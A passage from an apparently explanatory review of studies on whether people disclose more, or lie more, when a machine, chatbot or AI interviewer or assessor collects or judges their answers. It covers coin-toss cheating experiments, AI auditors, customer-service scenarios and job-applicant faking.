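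Gheyi and colleagues analysed only completed submissions, so they have no figures on people who gave up. Wuttke and colleagues' German study has a similar limit. People who finished the AI interview rated it at least as highly as the ordinary questionnaire that followed, but the share who finished depended on whether participants had to speak or type.

Comfort probably makes disclosure easier, and it is worth having for its own sake, especially in a health screening. But people can be comfortable while leaving out embarrassing details, and may even be comfortable because they left them out.

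### Do they admit more, and is it true?

In Liu and Yu's third study, either an AI interviewer called MimiTalk or a human interviewed 10 academic researchers about their use of AI. Liu and Yu report that the researchers who talked to MimiTalk were franker, particularly about academic integrity and unethical uses of AI. They base this on reading the transcripts and give no figures. With so few people, one unusually talkative researcher could have created that impression.

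Other details in the same study point the opposite way. The human interviews contained more specific accounts of bad experiences with AI, such as a philosopher's story of catching a system in a false statement about where an article came from. People also expressed less trust in AI to human interviewers, typically between 30% and 70%, compared with 40% to 80% to MimiTalk. Liu and Yu think MimiTalk may have provided a more neutral setting, but some people may have been polite about AI because an AI was asking. The two groups may also have differed to begin with. The researchers Liu and Yu quote from the AI interviews work in fields such as speech recognition, and speech recognition researchers probably trust AI more than philosophers do.

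There is other evidence that people can confide in a chatbot and still try to impress it. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study by Rhim and colleagues in which people disclosed more to chatbots with a more conversational style, but also gave slightly more socially desirable answers. A chatbot that seems more human may encourage people to confide in it while bringing back some of their wish to look good. The drinker might tell such a chatbot about his divorce and still claim to drink only two glasses a week.

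A voice interviewer can also record an honest answer incorrectly. In the first round of Leybzon and colleagues' telephone survey, if a respondent said "liberal" when the choices were "somewhat liberal" and "very liberal", the software sometimes picked "somewhat liberal" without checking. The researchers changed it to ask again. In Gheyi and colleagues' study, the system mistook one participant's cough for an answer. Tirumala and colleagues cite error rates of around 5% of words for the best English speech recognition, but about 11% on average for live transcription. A web form avoids such errors, which may partly offset any gain in candour from a voice interviewer, particularly if the misheard word is a number.

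Researchers could test whether people answer language-model interviewers more truthfully by repeating Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau's experiment with a language model. They would need a human interviewer for comparison, questions some people would prefer to avoid, and records to check the answers against. None of the studies of language-model interviewers above has all three. The older results make it reasonable to expect people to be somewhat more truthful with such a system than with a person, but they don't show how much of that difference remains when the machine chats, expresses sympathy and asks for details.

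### Who else will read the answers?

Weisband and Kiesler thought people confided in computers partly because their answers seemed to disappear. It is harder to believe that answers disappear when a chatbot quotes an earlier one back or a service keeps a list of past conversations on the screen.

In Gheyi and colleagues' study, 15 of the 66 participants named privacy as a weakness of the AI interview, and their concern was reasonable. Participants talked to ChatGPT through their own accounts, so the company that runs it processed everything they said and, depending on their settings, might have kept it or used it to train models. The instructions did not explain this in detail. The researchers told participants not to reveal confidential information about employers, clients or projects, which was sensible but also ruled out some of the franker things a software engineer might have said. People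 with stronger privacy concerns may not have taken part at all.

Guven and colleagues ran their language model on their own equipment, partly to keep the students' accounts from going to an outside company. This protects the students in any case, but it can make them more candid only if they know about it and believe it.

The sealed envelopes give some reason to think that people will accept a later reader as long as nobody reacts in the moment. But whoever opens the envelopes usually has hundreds to read and no interest in any one respondent. A recorded conversation linked to somebody's account may feel different. Gratch and colleagues' experiment can't show how people behave without anonymity, because they promised it to both groups. The drinker may not care what a machine thinks of him but still care who reads the transcript, especially if he thinks it could reach his employer or insurer.

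## Do people lie more to a machine when lying pays?

Survey respondents may have no reason to understate their drinking to a machine, but job applicants still have a reason to lie to one because they want the job. Economists study lying for gain by paying people according to answers that nobody can check, and comparing what people claim to a person with what they claim to a machine. In most of the experiments below, people are less honest with the machine. None of the experiments is a job interview. The machine usually only collects answers or serves a customer, though in one experiment it checks whether the answers are true.

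### Ten coin tosses

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, usually at home, and report the results. A table showed whether heads or tails would pay on each toss, and students earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each winning toss they reported. Nobody else saw the tosses, so nobody could prove that a particular student had lied.

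In the autumn of 2013, the researchers randomly assigned 257 students to report coin tosses to an experimenter by Skype call with the video off, to an experimenter by Skype text chat, or on an online form. A year later, they repeated the call and the form with 211 new students and added a call to an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters asking for each result. Students only had to answer "heads" or "tails", and they knew that nobody would question them about their answers. The machines therefore only collected answers, which is a small part of an AI interviewer's job, and did not assess the students as an AI assessor would.

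An honest group should report successes about half the time. Suppose a group makes 100 tosses, of which 50 succeed and 50 fail. Students report the successes truthfully, since they have no reason to turn down money, and they report some share *m* of the failures as successes. The reported success rate *p* is then

p = 0.5 + 0.5m

which gives a cheating rate of

m = (p − 0.5) / 0.5

Over the two years, students who called a person reported about 53.8% successes, and students who used the form reported about 61.7%. Dividing the excess over 50% by 0.5 gives cheating rates of 7.6% for the callers and 23.4% for the form users.

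| Year | How students reported | Students | Reported successes | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Call to a person | 85 | 53.5% | 7.0% |
| 2013 | Text chat with a person | 86 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| 2013 | Online form | 86 | 62.0% | 24.0% |
| 2014 | Call to a person | 67 | 54.0% | 8.0% |
| 2014 | Call to a recorded voice | 69 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| 2014 | Online form | 75 | 61.3% | 22.6% |

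The cheating rate is the share of failed tosses that students misreported, not the share of students who cheated. A rate of 23.4% could mean that about a quarter of the students lied about every failure, or that every student lied about roughly one failure in four. A news item from the University of Michigan School of Information, *Cohn* (2022), reports that 9% of participants cheated with a person and 22% with a "bot", but those figures match the shares of misreported tosses. The "bot" was only a form or a recording. The average student claimed only about 2.30 francs too much on the form and about 0.80 francs too much when calling a person.

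The estimate that people cheat three times as much with a machine is rough. In 2013, the margin of error for the cheating rate ran from 0% to 14% for the call and from 16% to about 32% for the form. The existence of a gap is much more certain, since a gap of almost the same size appeared in both years.

The gap seems to depend on whether a person was there to receive the report. Students who called a recorded voice spoke aloud and heard the experimenters' voices, as they would have on a call to a person, but they cheated at two and a half times the rate of students who did call a person. Their cheating did not differ detectably from that of students who used the form. Among students who reported to a person, typing instead of speaking also made no detectable difference to cheating. Two earlier studies that Maréchal and colleagues cite found no significant difference between telephone and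 computer reports, but both changed the medium and the presence of a person at the same time.

Students also told bigger lies to machines. By chance, 5.5% of honest students would get eight or more successes, but 8.4% of students who reported to a person claimed that many, as did 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven successes were about equally common with people and machines, and more common with both than chance would produce. So students did cheat when reporting to a person, but they tended to keep their claims believable. The hotel applicant might similarly tell a human interviewer that the guest thanked her when he hadn't, but tell the lie about the drunken guest only to a machine.

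### Who prefers to report to a machine?

In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues asked 380 new students to toss a coin ten times and report the results on a form. On average, the students reported success on 58.4% of tosses, a cheating rate of about 17%. The students then tossed the coin ten more times and chose whether to report those results on a form or by calling an experimenter.

About half the students chose each option. The chance of choosing the form rose by 5.9 percentage points for every success above five that a student had reported in the first round. A student who had claimed nine successes was therefore roughly 24 points more likely to choose it than one who had claimed five. Some students who claimed nine were just lucky, so the true link between cheating and preferring the form should be stronger than the measured one.

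The researchers suggest that companies could use this choice to look for fraud, by offering customers both options and checking more carefully on those who avoid a human. They invited a random quarter of the students to report their second set of tosses, and 88 did. Those who had chosen to call a person reported 59.7% successes, a cheating rate of 19%, and those who had chosen the form reported 65.9%, a rate of 32%. Both rates are higher than in the first experiment, perhaps because honest students had less to gain by turning up. The choice would be a poor test of any one person, because some people who choose the call still cheat, and many honest people prefer a form because it is quicker or because they dislike telephone calls. An employer who treated a preference for an AI interviewer as a warning sign would therefore suspect many honest applicants and clear many dishonest ones.

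### Does a chatbot have the same effect?

Biener and Waeber (2024), in *Would I lie to you?*, used a chatbot that could hold a conversation, unlike the machines in Zurich. Participants privately saw the result of a random draw that determined their pay, then reported it to either the chatbot or a person. The researchers also varied how strongly the chatbot or person showed signs of *agency*, the ability to act on its own account. These signs made participants more honest with a person but not with a chatbot. When the signs were present, participants were more honest with the person than with the chatbot. In an earlier working paper, *Man vs. Machine* (2020), the same researchers reported that participants were least honest with a chatbot that could not show agency and most honest with a person who could.

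One of their results doesn't fit the Zurich experiments. Participants were as honest on an ordinary online form as in a chat with another person, whereas the Zurich students cheated on a form about as much as they did with a recorded voice. If people lied simply because nobody was there, they should have lied more on the form in both sets of experiments. The difference may be due to chance or to the details of the tasks. People may also see a form as a document that somebody will eventually read, and a chatbot as an audience that is easy to fool. Either way, an organisation that replaces a form with a chatbot can't assume that people will be just as honest.

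### Customers and AI service agents

Businesses also have a practical interest in this question, because they often rely on customers to report losses and mistakes honestly. *No one is watching*, published by Espartel, Rohden and Araújo in July 2026, reports four studies of it. Participants only imagined dealing with the AI, a customer service agent that didn't interview or score anyone.

In a pilot study, 94 people in Britain read about a traveller called Sam whose lost belongings were worth £500. The airline would pay up to £1,500 without asking for proof. Participants expected Sam to claim £807 on average if an AI handled the request, and £726 if an employee did. The study measured what participants expected of Sam, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

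The later studies asked people about their own behaviour. Participants imagined buying a laptop with help from a chat agent, either an employee named Alex or a chatbot. The agent mistakenly took an extra £200 off the price, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to keep quiet and keep the money. Among 128 people, the average was 5.41 with the chatbot and 4.74 with Alex (d ≈ 0.36).

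The other results are less convincing. A study of 241 people found a gap of similar size, with averages of 6.56 and 5.87, but Espartel and colleagues must have misreported either the numbers or the scale. They give a standard deviation of 2.53 for the higher average, which is impossible for ratings between 1 and 7 that average 6.56. In the last study, of 196 people, the gap was smaller (4.94 against 4.46) and not statistically significant. When participants had to choose between keeping the money and reporting the mistake, the type of agent made no detectable difference.

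The scenarios also differed in more than the type of agent. Alex "responded personally" and apologised for the inconvenience, while the chatbot followed "its automated protocol". Participants may have wanted to repay Alex's courtesy, or worried that Alex would get into trouble for the mistake. Either motive would make them more willing to tell Alex about it, even if they didn't care what Alex thought of them. Keeping quiet about somebody else's mistake is also less serious than making up a story in an interview.

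### When someone may check

Unlike the Zurich students, job applicants risk punishment if they lie, because an employer can call a referee or ask for a certificate. Protte and Djawadi (2025) added that risk in *Human vs. algorithmic auditors*, which compared a human checker with a simple program that followed fixed rules. Participants in every group typed their reports into a computer, so the experiment is closer to a test of an AI assessor than of an AI interviewer.

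Each of 170 students at Paderborn University drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. The researchers then picked one winner per session, who could receive €15 times the number reported, up to €90. Everyone else got €7.50. The students didn't know that 95 of the 100 cards in the urn were numbered 2. The researchers could therefore tell that nearly anyone who reported a higher number was lying, whereas a coin-toss experiment can't identify individual lies.

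The checker then decided in two steps whether to punish the winner. If *r* is the number reported and *a* the actual number, the chance of a check was *r*/10. If the check exposed an exaggeration, the chance of punishment was (*r* − *a*)/*r*. Multiplying the two gives

chance of punishment = (r − a) / 10

so each extra point of exaggeration added ten percentage points of risk. A winner who was punished received only €7.50 times the actual number. The payments for a winner who drew a 2 work out as follows:

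| Number reported | Chance of punishment | Payment if not punished | Payment if punished | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the truth) | 0% | €30 | – | €30 |
| 3 | 10% | €45 | €15 | €42 |
| 4 | 20% | €60 | €15 | €51 |
| 5 | 30% | €75 | €15 | €57 |
| 6 | 40% | €90 | €15 | €60 |

The biggest lie paid best on average, but a cautious person might well prefer to report a 4. To work this out, a student had to know the rules, which were the same for everyone. The researchers explained them to about half of the students and told the rest only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the payment.

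Students exaggerated about as much with the machine checking as with a person when they knew the rules. When they didn't know the rules, they exaggerated more with the machine than with a person, and more than with the machine whose rules they knew. With the unexplained machine, fewer students told small lies, and more either told the truth or claimed the maximum.

Protte and Djawadi suggested that vague rules might push people to extremes because somebody who can't tell how much riskier a big lie is than a small one has little reason to stop at the small one. But that applies to a human checker with vague rules too, so it can't by itself explain why students lied more to the machine. Perhaps, not knowing the rules, they assumed a machine would be easier to get past, or felt that being caught by one would be less embarrassing. Each group had only 38 to 48 people, so there could still be a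 modest difference in how much people lie to the human and the machine under clear rules.

Levashina and Campion proposed that faking depends on whether people think anyone can check their answers. The Paderborn experiment suggests that it also depends on how precisely people can judge the risk of being caught. Applicants rarely know how an AI system checks what they say, if it checks at all, so they are more like the students in the experiment who didn't know the rules. Explaining how a system catches lies is different from explaining what it rewards, which is the usual subject of research on explained criteria in hiring.

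Checking looked less useful in the study of imaginary laptop purchases. Espartel and colleagues told some of the 241 participants that the company audited its discounts frequently, and told others that it would never notice the mistake. The gap between the chatbot and Alex was about the same in both groups.

### Is it concern about what others think?

Maréchal and colleagues explain their results by social image concern. Much of their evidence is that students were more honest when somebody heard or read the report as the student gave it, even though the experimenters knew every student's name and would eventually see every report, including those from the form and the recorded voice. If students had worried only about what somebody might conclude later, all the methods should have produced equally honest reports. This fits the sealed-envelope surveys, in which people were franker even though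 somebody would read their answers later.

The evidence gave less support to other explanations. If students had feared losing their money, the more cautious ones should have cheated less, especially with a person, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. Students reported the same low level of time pressure with people and machines. Sharing a gender or native language with the experimenter made no detectable difference to their behavior. Some students may still have dreaded a cough or a pause on the line, but the researchers reply that only someone who cares about disapproval would mind a cough.

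They also described the experiment to 156 people online and asked them to imagine taking part. These people expected to care much less about the experimenter's opinion when reporting to the recorded voice than when calling a person, by about 1.5 standard deviations. But they overestimated the machine's effect, predicting that students would report 7.3 successes to the recorded voice and 5.9 to a person. The real averages were 6.0 and 5.4. This is a reason to be careful with any study in which people only imagine dealing with an AI, including the laptop experiments.

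In those experiments, participants who imagined the chatbot felt less judged, and those who felt less judged were more willing to keep the money. Feeling less judged statistically accounted for the difference between the chatbot and Alex. The researchers then tried to make some participants feel judged by having them first write about a time they had worried about somebody's bad opinion. The exercise didn't change how judged they felt by the chatbot, which suggests that a general reminder of other people's opinions isn't enough.

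Guilt is a plausible alternative to social image concern as an explanation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, argue that people expect to feel less guilty about cheating an AI. They also found less unethical behaviour when the AI had humanlike features, and they ruled out differences in how well people thought it could detect cheating as the explanation. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* found that people behaved worse toward an AI in the role of a servant than toward one in the role of a partner. It attributes this to another explanation, moral disengagement, which means finding ways to see a wrong act as acceptable. Espartel and colleagues tested moral disengagement and found no support for it, but they report no test of guilt.

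The coin tosses can't separate guilt from concern about social image. A student who claims ten successes looks more suspicious than one who claims six, but has also taken more money, so both explanations predict fewer big lies to a person. A better test would let people cheat a person who would never learn what they had claimed. If they still held back, guilt would be the more likely reason. The answer could help employers decide how to discourage lying. Telling applicants that a recruiter will listen to the recording might restrain those who worry about their image. Those who lie because they feel they are harming nobody might respond better to a reminder that an honest applicant could lose the job.

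### How much is a coin toss like an interview answer?

The way people report coin tosses is some indication of their honesty outside the laboratory. Maréchal and colleagues cite studies in which people who reported suspiciously many successes in such tasks were also more likely to break prison rules, misbehave at school, miss work or travel without a ticket. But it doesn't follow that the difference between reporting to a person and reporting to a machine carries over to job interviews.

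The Zurich students were paid for whatever they claimed, believable or not. To lie, they only had to say "heads" instead of "tails", and the researchers had promised not to ask about it. An applicant gets nothing for an absurd story, so she has a reason to keep her lies plausible even if she doesn't care what a machine thinks of her. She also needs some skill to invent the story and keep it consistent if the system asks for details.

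The coin tosses also differ from interviews in how lying affects a person's image. Nobody admires a person for getting eight heads, so the students could gain only money by lying, and they risked looking like cheats. An applicant who makes up a good story can also win admiration, but that may be less of a reason to lie when the interviewer is a machine. The coin tosses measure only the effect of reduced embarrassment, so they probably overstate how much more applicants would lie to an AI interviewer than to a person.

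Applicants may also care how an AI assessor rates them because its ratings can help to decide who gets the job. That gives them a motive to work out which answers score well and to exaggerate accordingly, even if they feel no shame in front of it. The students had no such motive, because the form and the recorded voice played no part in deciding what they earned.

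## Do job applicants exaggerate more when an AI judges them?

Experiments that put people in the position of a job applicant give conflicting results. In two of the four studies below, people took part in an interview and deceived less when an AI did some or all of the judging. In the other two, people were more inclined to deceive an AI interviewer than a human one, but those studies dealt with intentions and an imagined interview, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

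### Less faking for an AI assessor

In *Is anybody listening?*, Langer, König and Hemsing (2020) gave 124 people, mostly German students, a practice job interview online. Participants recorded spoken answers without a live interviewer. Beforehand, the researchers told half of them that software would rate their answers and the other half that a person would. The AI's only role was to rate the answers, and it did not ask any questions.

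Afterwards, participants reported how much honest and deceptive impression management they had used. Those who expected software to rate them reported less of the deceptive kind. They also gave shorter answers and felt they had less chance to show what they could do.

The shorter answers make the result harder to interpret. If the hotel applicant answers in three sentences, she probably leaves out the story she would have invented about a drunken guest, but she may also leave out a true story about a grateful one. Langer and colleagues' participants may have lied less because they were trying less hard rather than because they were more honest.

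The result also depends on participants' own reports of deception. Some may have admitted to less because they worried that software would check the questionnaire too. Feeling less ashamed of fooling software can't explain the result, because it would have led participants to admit to more deception.

The second study separates kinds of faking that interview researchers often distinguish. *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions* (Bill et al., 2020) defines them. *Image protection* is hiding facts that would count against you, such as the hotel applicant's own part in giving away the guest's room. *Slight image creation* is exaggeration, such as turning five minutes of shouting into half an hour. *Extensive image creation* is invention, such as making up the drunken guest. Applicants can also flatter the interviewer insincerely.

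*Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (Suen and Hung, 2023) reports a field study of 144 pairs, each consisting of an interviewee and an interviewer or assessor. The interviews were either one-way recordings or live video calls. In some interviews of each format, AI helped with the assessment, but it never asked the questions. The researchers measured deception by combining the interviewees' own reports with the interviewers' impressions.

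Interviewees used less of every kind of deception in one-way interviews than in live ones. In both formats, they also invented less (a behavior called "extensive image creation") when AI assisted the assessment. This result is narrower than Langer and colleagues' because it concerns only invention. An applicant could invent less and still exaggerate real events, for example by stretching five minutes to half an hour. The groups were also small, averaging 36 pairs each.

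The interviewers had trouble noticing deception, except for extensive faking in one-way interviews. Most of the comparison therefore depends on the interviewees' own reports.

Suen has also worked on research that suggests the opposite. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* lists him as a coauthor of experiments in which applicants embellished more when an AI judged them, unless someone explained how the AI worked.

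### More faking for an AI interviewer

Agnihotri and Bhattacharya (2025) found in *Do job candidates fake to AI?* that people were more likely to intend to fake when an AI interviewed them than when a human did. People's beliefs about how well each interviewer could detect faking partly explained the difference, so presumably they expected the AI to be easier to fool. This agrees with Levashina and Campion's proposal that applicants are more willing to fake when they think the interviewer is naive. The size of the effect depended on how conscientious people were and on whether the head of human resources or the chief executive had warned them against deception.

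Yang, Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The Impact of AI Interviews on Candidates' Deceptive Impression Management*, also found more deception in AI interviews. They gave 200 people a scenario involving an interview with either an AI or a human. People in the AI group expected to feel less guilty, and those who felt less guilty were more inclined to deceive. The pattern was strongest among anxious people.

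The guilt explanation matches Kim and colleagues' finding that consumers expected to feel less guilty about cheating an AI. But Yang and colleagues measured guilt instead of changing it, so the low guilt could be a result of the plan to deceive rather than its cause. Someone who has already decided to exaggerate may play down how guilty he would feel. Guilt and the fear of getting caught could also both affect how much applicants exaggerate. An applicant might think that an AI won't notice her lie and that the lie won't hurt anybody.

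It is less clear why anxiety matters. Anxious applicants may have more reason to fake because they doubt that the truth will be good enough, but guilt may usually stop them. If so, they would change their behaviour the most when an AI interviewer removes that guilt.

Lying is also easier in an imagined interview than in a real one, because it doesn't require what Levashina and Campion call capacity, the ability to fake. On a questionnaire, the hotel applicant can say she would make up a story, but she doesn't have to think of one.

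| Study | Who asked | Who judged | Real or imagined | Faking with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Nobody live; participants recorded answers | A human or an AI, according to the notice | Real practice interview, with no job at stake | Less |
| Suen and Hung | A human, or nobody live | Humans, with or without AI assistance | Real interviews in a field study | Less invention |
| Agnihotri and Bhattacharya | An AI or a human | Not separated from asking | Intentions only | More |
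| Yang and colleagues | An AI or a human | Not separated from asking | Imagined interview | More |

### Why do the results differ?

The studies that found less faking used an AI assessor and an interview that took place, while those that found more used an AI interviewer and asked about intentions or an imagined situation. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and these four studies can't show which one does.

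Neither difference explains everything. In the writing-job experiment in *From Opacity to Transparency*, applicants actually recorded answers for an AI assessor and still admitted to making up the most when nobody had explained the AI to them. So an AI assessor doesn't always reduce faking, even in a real interview.

#### Imagined and real interviews

There is good evidence that people behave differently in interviews than they expect to. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reports several studies that tested warnings against lying on German speakers. In one, 213 people imagined a video interview for an attractive job and rated how much they would fake. In another, 102 people went through a simulated video interview with a human interviewer and then rated how much they had faked. The two studies used nearly the same questionnaire, with a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who received no warning, the average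 rating was 2.30 for the imagined interview and 1.30 for the simulated one.

The two groups were different people, and those in the simulation may have lied more than they admitted. They were also competing for a €50 prize rather than a job. Even so, the gap is large on a scale where 1 means no faking, which suggests that answers about imagined interviews overstate how much people fake.

People might overstate their faking equally for an AI and a human, which wouldn't reverse a result. But imagining an interview can also create a difference between groups that doesn't appear in a simulated interview. People who imagined a warning about lie detection rated the interview as much less fair than people who imagined no warning (about 2.6 against 3.49 out of 5, d of about 0.9). In the simulated interviews, the fairness ratings were almost identical, at 3.09 and 3.14 with the two warnings and 3.13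 without. Each simulated group had only 34 people, too few to rule out a small effect, but a difference as large as the imagined one would very probably have shown up.

The same thing could have happened in the research on AI interviewers. When people imagine talking to a machine, they have little to think about except that it is a machine. In an actual interview, they also have to understand the question, choose an example and watch the time. People who imagined the Zurich coin tosses similarly overestimated the effect of the recorded voice.

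#### Live feedback

Suen and Hung found less deception in recorded interviews than in live calls, possibly because applicants in a live interview can adjust their stories when the interviewer nods or frowns. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* also cites research by Basch and colleagues (2021), who found less impression management in videoconference interviews than in face-to-face ones. Their measure mixed honest tactics with deceptive ones, and the average was still around the middle of the scale.

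However, missing feedback can't explain why Langer and colleagues' participants faked less for software, since neither group had feedback. It also doesn't easily explain why people expected to deceive an AI interviewer more. If they thought the AI would be harder to read than a person, they should have expected it to be harder to adjust their lies to suit it.

Feedback matters more to how far the results apply. A conversational AI that asks follow-up questions gives applicants some of the hints they don't get when recording answers. Probing by a human interviewer increased the faking reported by students in Levashina and Campion's research, and probing by an AI might do the same. If so, results from one-way interviews would overstate how well AI discourages lying.

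#### Country and time

Country doesn't explain the split very well. Langer and colleagues' participants were mostly German. Suen and Hung had funding from Taiwan's National Science Council, and Yang and colleagues work in Shanghai. If each team recruited locally, people in Taiwan reacted to AI in roughly the same way as people in Germany and in the opposite way to people in mainland China. Culture may still matter, but testing that would require running the same experiment in several countries.

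The studies' dates fit the difference in their findings better. Those that found less faking appeared in 2020 and 2023, and those that found more appeared in 2025 and 2026. Langer and colleagues called theirs the first empirical study of how automatic evaluation affects applicants' behaviour, so few of their participants can have known what to expect. Since then, AI has become common in hiring. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, cite estimates that more than half of American firms use AI-based tools in recruitment, as do 94% to 98% of the Fortune 500.

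People may have become more willing to lie to AI because they are less afraid that it will catch them. A student in 2020 may have imagined that software could hear a lie in her voice, while an applicant in 2026 has probably used a chatbot and seen it accept something untrue. This explanation would fit Agnihotri and Bhattacharya's finding about detection, but it is only a guess, because the studies differ in their methods as well as their dates. Researchers could test it by repeating Langer and colleagues' experiment with the same notices and questions.

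Applicants may also have found new ways to fake that the usual questionnaires miss. Sakib and colleagues describe applicants who had language models write polished answers and used AI voices to deliver them. Someone who reads out a chatbot's answer may not think of it as telling a fictional story, even if the experience in it never happened. Sakib and colleagues also found 18 Reddit users and five interviewees who had exaggerated their energy, cheerfulness or facial expressions because they assumed the system was tracking them. One wrote of having "smiled like a maniac". An applicant who does this but describes her work accurately could score low on a questionnaire about invented experience.

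### Do warnings against lying work?

Employers could try to prevent faking by warning applicants that they will check for it, and such warnings sound effective to applicants. In the first study in *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, 148 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether various measures would stop them from answering dishonestly in a video interview. A check of the recorded answers for signs of faking averaged 4.03. Algorithms that looked for dishonesty in their gestures and expressions, or in how they spoke, each averaged 3.86. Being told only that AI would evaluate the interview averaged 3.22, slightly above the midpoint of 3.

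The researchers then tested the most promising warnings. They told one group that the organisation would use criteria-based content analysis to check what they said for signs of dishonesty, and another that an algorithm would analyse their voice and body language. A third group received no warning. In the imagined interviews, intentions to fake were practically the same across the groups, at 2.31, 2.28 and 2.30.

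The simulated interviews were a stronger test because participants could miss out on money by lying. A human interviewer asked five questions, such as "How do you handle criticism?", and the three best candidates would each receive €50. The interviewer told the warned groups that they would lose their chance of the prize if the analysis showed they had been dishonest. The supposed AI algorithm therefore assessed honesty but did not conduct the interview.

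People clearly noticed the warnings. With either one, they rated the likelihood that somebody would verify their honesty at over 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.35 without a warning. But they didn't report less faking. It averaged 1.35 with the warning about content, 1.40 with the warning about the algorithm and 1.30 with no warning, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Allowing for the margin of error, the algorithm warning could have reduced faking by at most about 0.05 points. This is limited evidence against the warnings, because people without one reported so little faking that no warning could have reduced it by more than 0.30.

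Earlier results were mixed. According to *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, Law and colleagues (2016) found that people faked less in an interview after hearing that it contained questions that could measure honesty. Telling people that honesty was the right thing to do had no such effect. A combined warning, which mentioned the honesty questions and offered honest candidates a chance at a $50 prize, also failed to reduce faking, even though it contained the information that had worked by itself. The reward may have distracted people from the threat, or the one positive result may have been due to chance.

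Bill and colleagues tested a more concrete threat by asking people to imagine that the employer would check their answers with referees they had named, such as former supervisors, and would exclude anyone who lied. This hardly changed people's intentions to fake, but it slightly increased their intentions to use honest impression management. They may have planned to make more of their real strengths because inventing new ones looked riskier.

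Researchers have studied warnings for longer in personality tests and similar questionnaires. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* describes a review by Dwight and Donovan (2003) of 15 studies, most of them with real job applicants or military recruits. Telling people that the test could identify faking had almost no effect on scores. Warnings that mentioned consequences lowered scores slightly, which suggests they reduced exaggeration a little.

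The most favourable evidence for warnings with an AI interviewer comes from Agnihotri and Bhattacharya, who found that a warning from a senior executive changed how strongly the AI affected intentions to fake. But a warning could narrow the difference between an AI and a human interviewer and still leave a lot of faking with both. It is also unclear whether people who say they would heed the executive would do so in an interview. The evidence so far doesn't justify relying on a warning to make applicants honest, least of all a vague claim that an algorithm can detect lying.

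### Has anyone measured honesty when an AI interviews real applicants?

No published experiment appears to have measured the honesty of real job applicants interviewed by a conversational AI. The closest is probably *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024), in which different AI interfaces raised or lowered candidates' honest and deceptive impression management, but it used one-way interviews.

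Two field experiments used a live AI interviewer. Jabarian and Henkel studied 70,000 applicants, and Aka and colleagues (2025) compared applicants interviewed by an AI with others who had no interview. According to Avery and colleagues, both experiments measured how applicants fared later in the hiring process, when humans evaluated them. An applicant can do well at that stage because the AI brought out her real strengths or because she exaggerated them, so her success doesn't show whether she was honest with the AI.

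Avery and colleagues' own experiment also came close to answering this question. They advertised real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited 2,535 of the applicants to record answers to preset questions, and told some that AI would evaluate the recordings and others that the hiring team would. Langer and colleagues had made the same comparison, but on a much smaller scale and without actual jobs at stake. In both studies, the AI was an assessor and not an interviewer. But Avery and colleagues studied who finished the interview, how they scored and how their careers went over the next year, and none of those outcomes shows who lied.

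It would have been hard to tell from the answers whether applicants exaggerated more when an AI judged them. The questions were about events that seldom leave a record, such as a time when the applicant did the right thing despite easier options. The researchers matched about 80% of applicants to LinkedIn profiles, but people write those themselves and may exaggerate there too.

A better experiment would vary the interviewer and the judge separately. Some applicants would answer an AI and others a person, and within each group, some would know that an AI would score them and others that a person would. Some questions would ask for facts the researchers could verify, such as employment dates, qualifications or earlier test results. The experiment could then show whether applicants lie more because of the interviewer or the judge, without relying on them to admit it afterwards.

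The researchers would also have to track who refuses to take part. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, 85% of applicants who faced no interview confirmed that they were still interested in the job. Of those invited to a live video call with a human, 68% took part, but only 40% of those invited to record their answers did so. Telling applicants that AI would judge their recordings lowered completion by about three more percentage points, which could be chance. So comparing human and AI judges within recorded interviews should involve roughly similar people, but comparing recorded interviews with live ones could be misleading if honest applicants are more likely than others to decline a recorded interview.

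## What do applicants believe an AI wants to see?

An applicant can change her answers for an AI without inventing anything. Suppose the hotel applicant calmed her guest partly by reading his mood and partly by searching the booking system methodically for a free room, but has time to describe only one of these in detail. She may talk about the guest's feelings if she expects a person to judge her, and about the booking system if she expects software to, because she assumes that software gives more credit for method than for tact.

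In 12 studies with a total of 13,342 people, Goergen and colleagues found that people who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. The researchers attributed this to a common belief that AI values analysis and neglects emotion and intuition. The AI was only an assessor in these studies, and participants rated or ranked their own qualities instead of answering interview questions.

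The shift could be honest or deceptive impression management, depending on how analytical the person really is. The averages can't show how many people did each.

### Describing yourself to an AI assessor

Applicants may suspect that software is judging them even when nobody has said so. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had applied for jobs through Equalture, a company that assesses applicants with games and hadn't told them who or what assessed them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), the average guess was 4.69. Those who suspected that an algorithm was more involved also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was weak (0.12).

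The researchers then posted two advertisements on the freelancing site Upwork, seeking someone to plan a real event. The advertisements differed only in whether they named an AI or a human as the assessor. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Among 278 freelancers, the average self-rating was 4.41 when the assessor was an AI and 4.02 when it was a human (d = 0.25).

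These freelancers wanted a real job, which makes the study more realistic than most of the others. But the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment on Upwork, and the confidence interval for d ran from 0.01 to 0.49. They also asked freelancers to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which probably encouraged them to tailor their answers.

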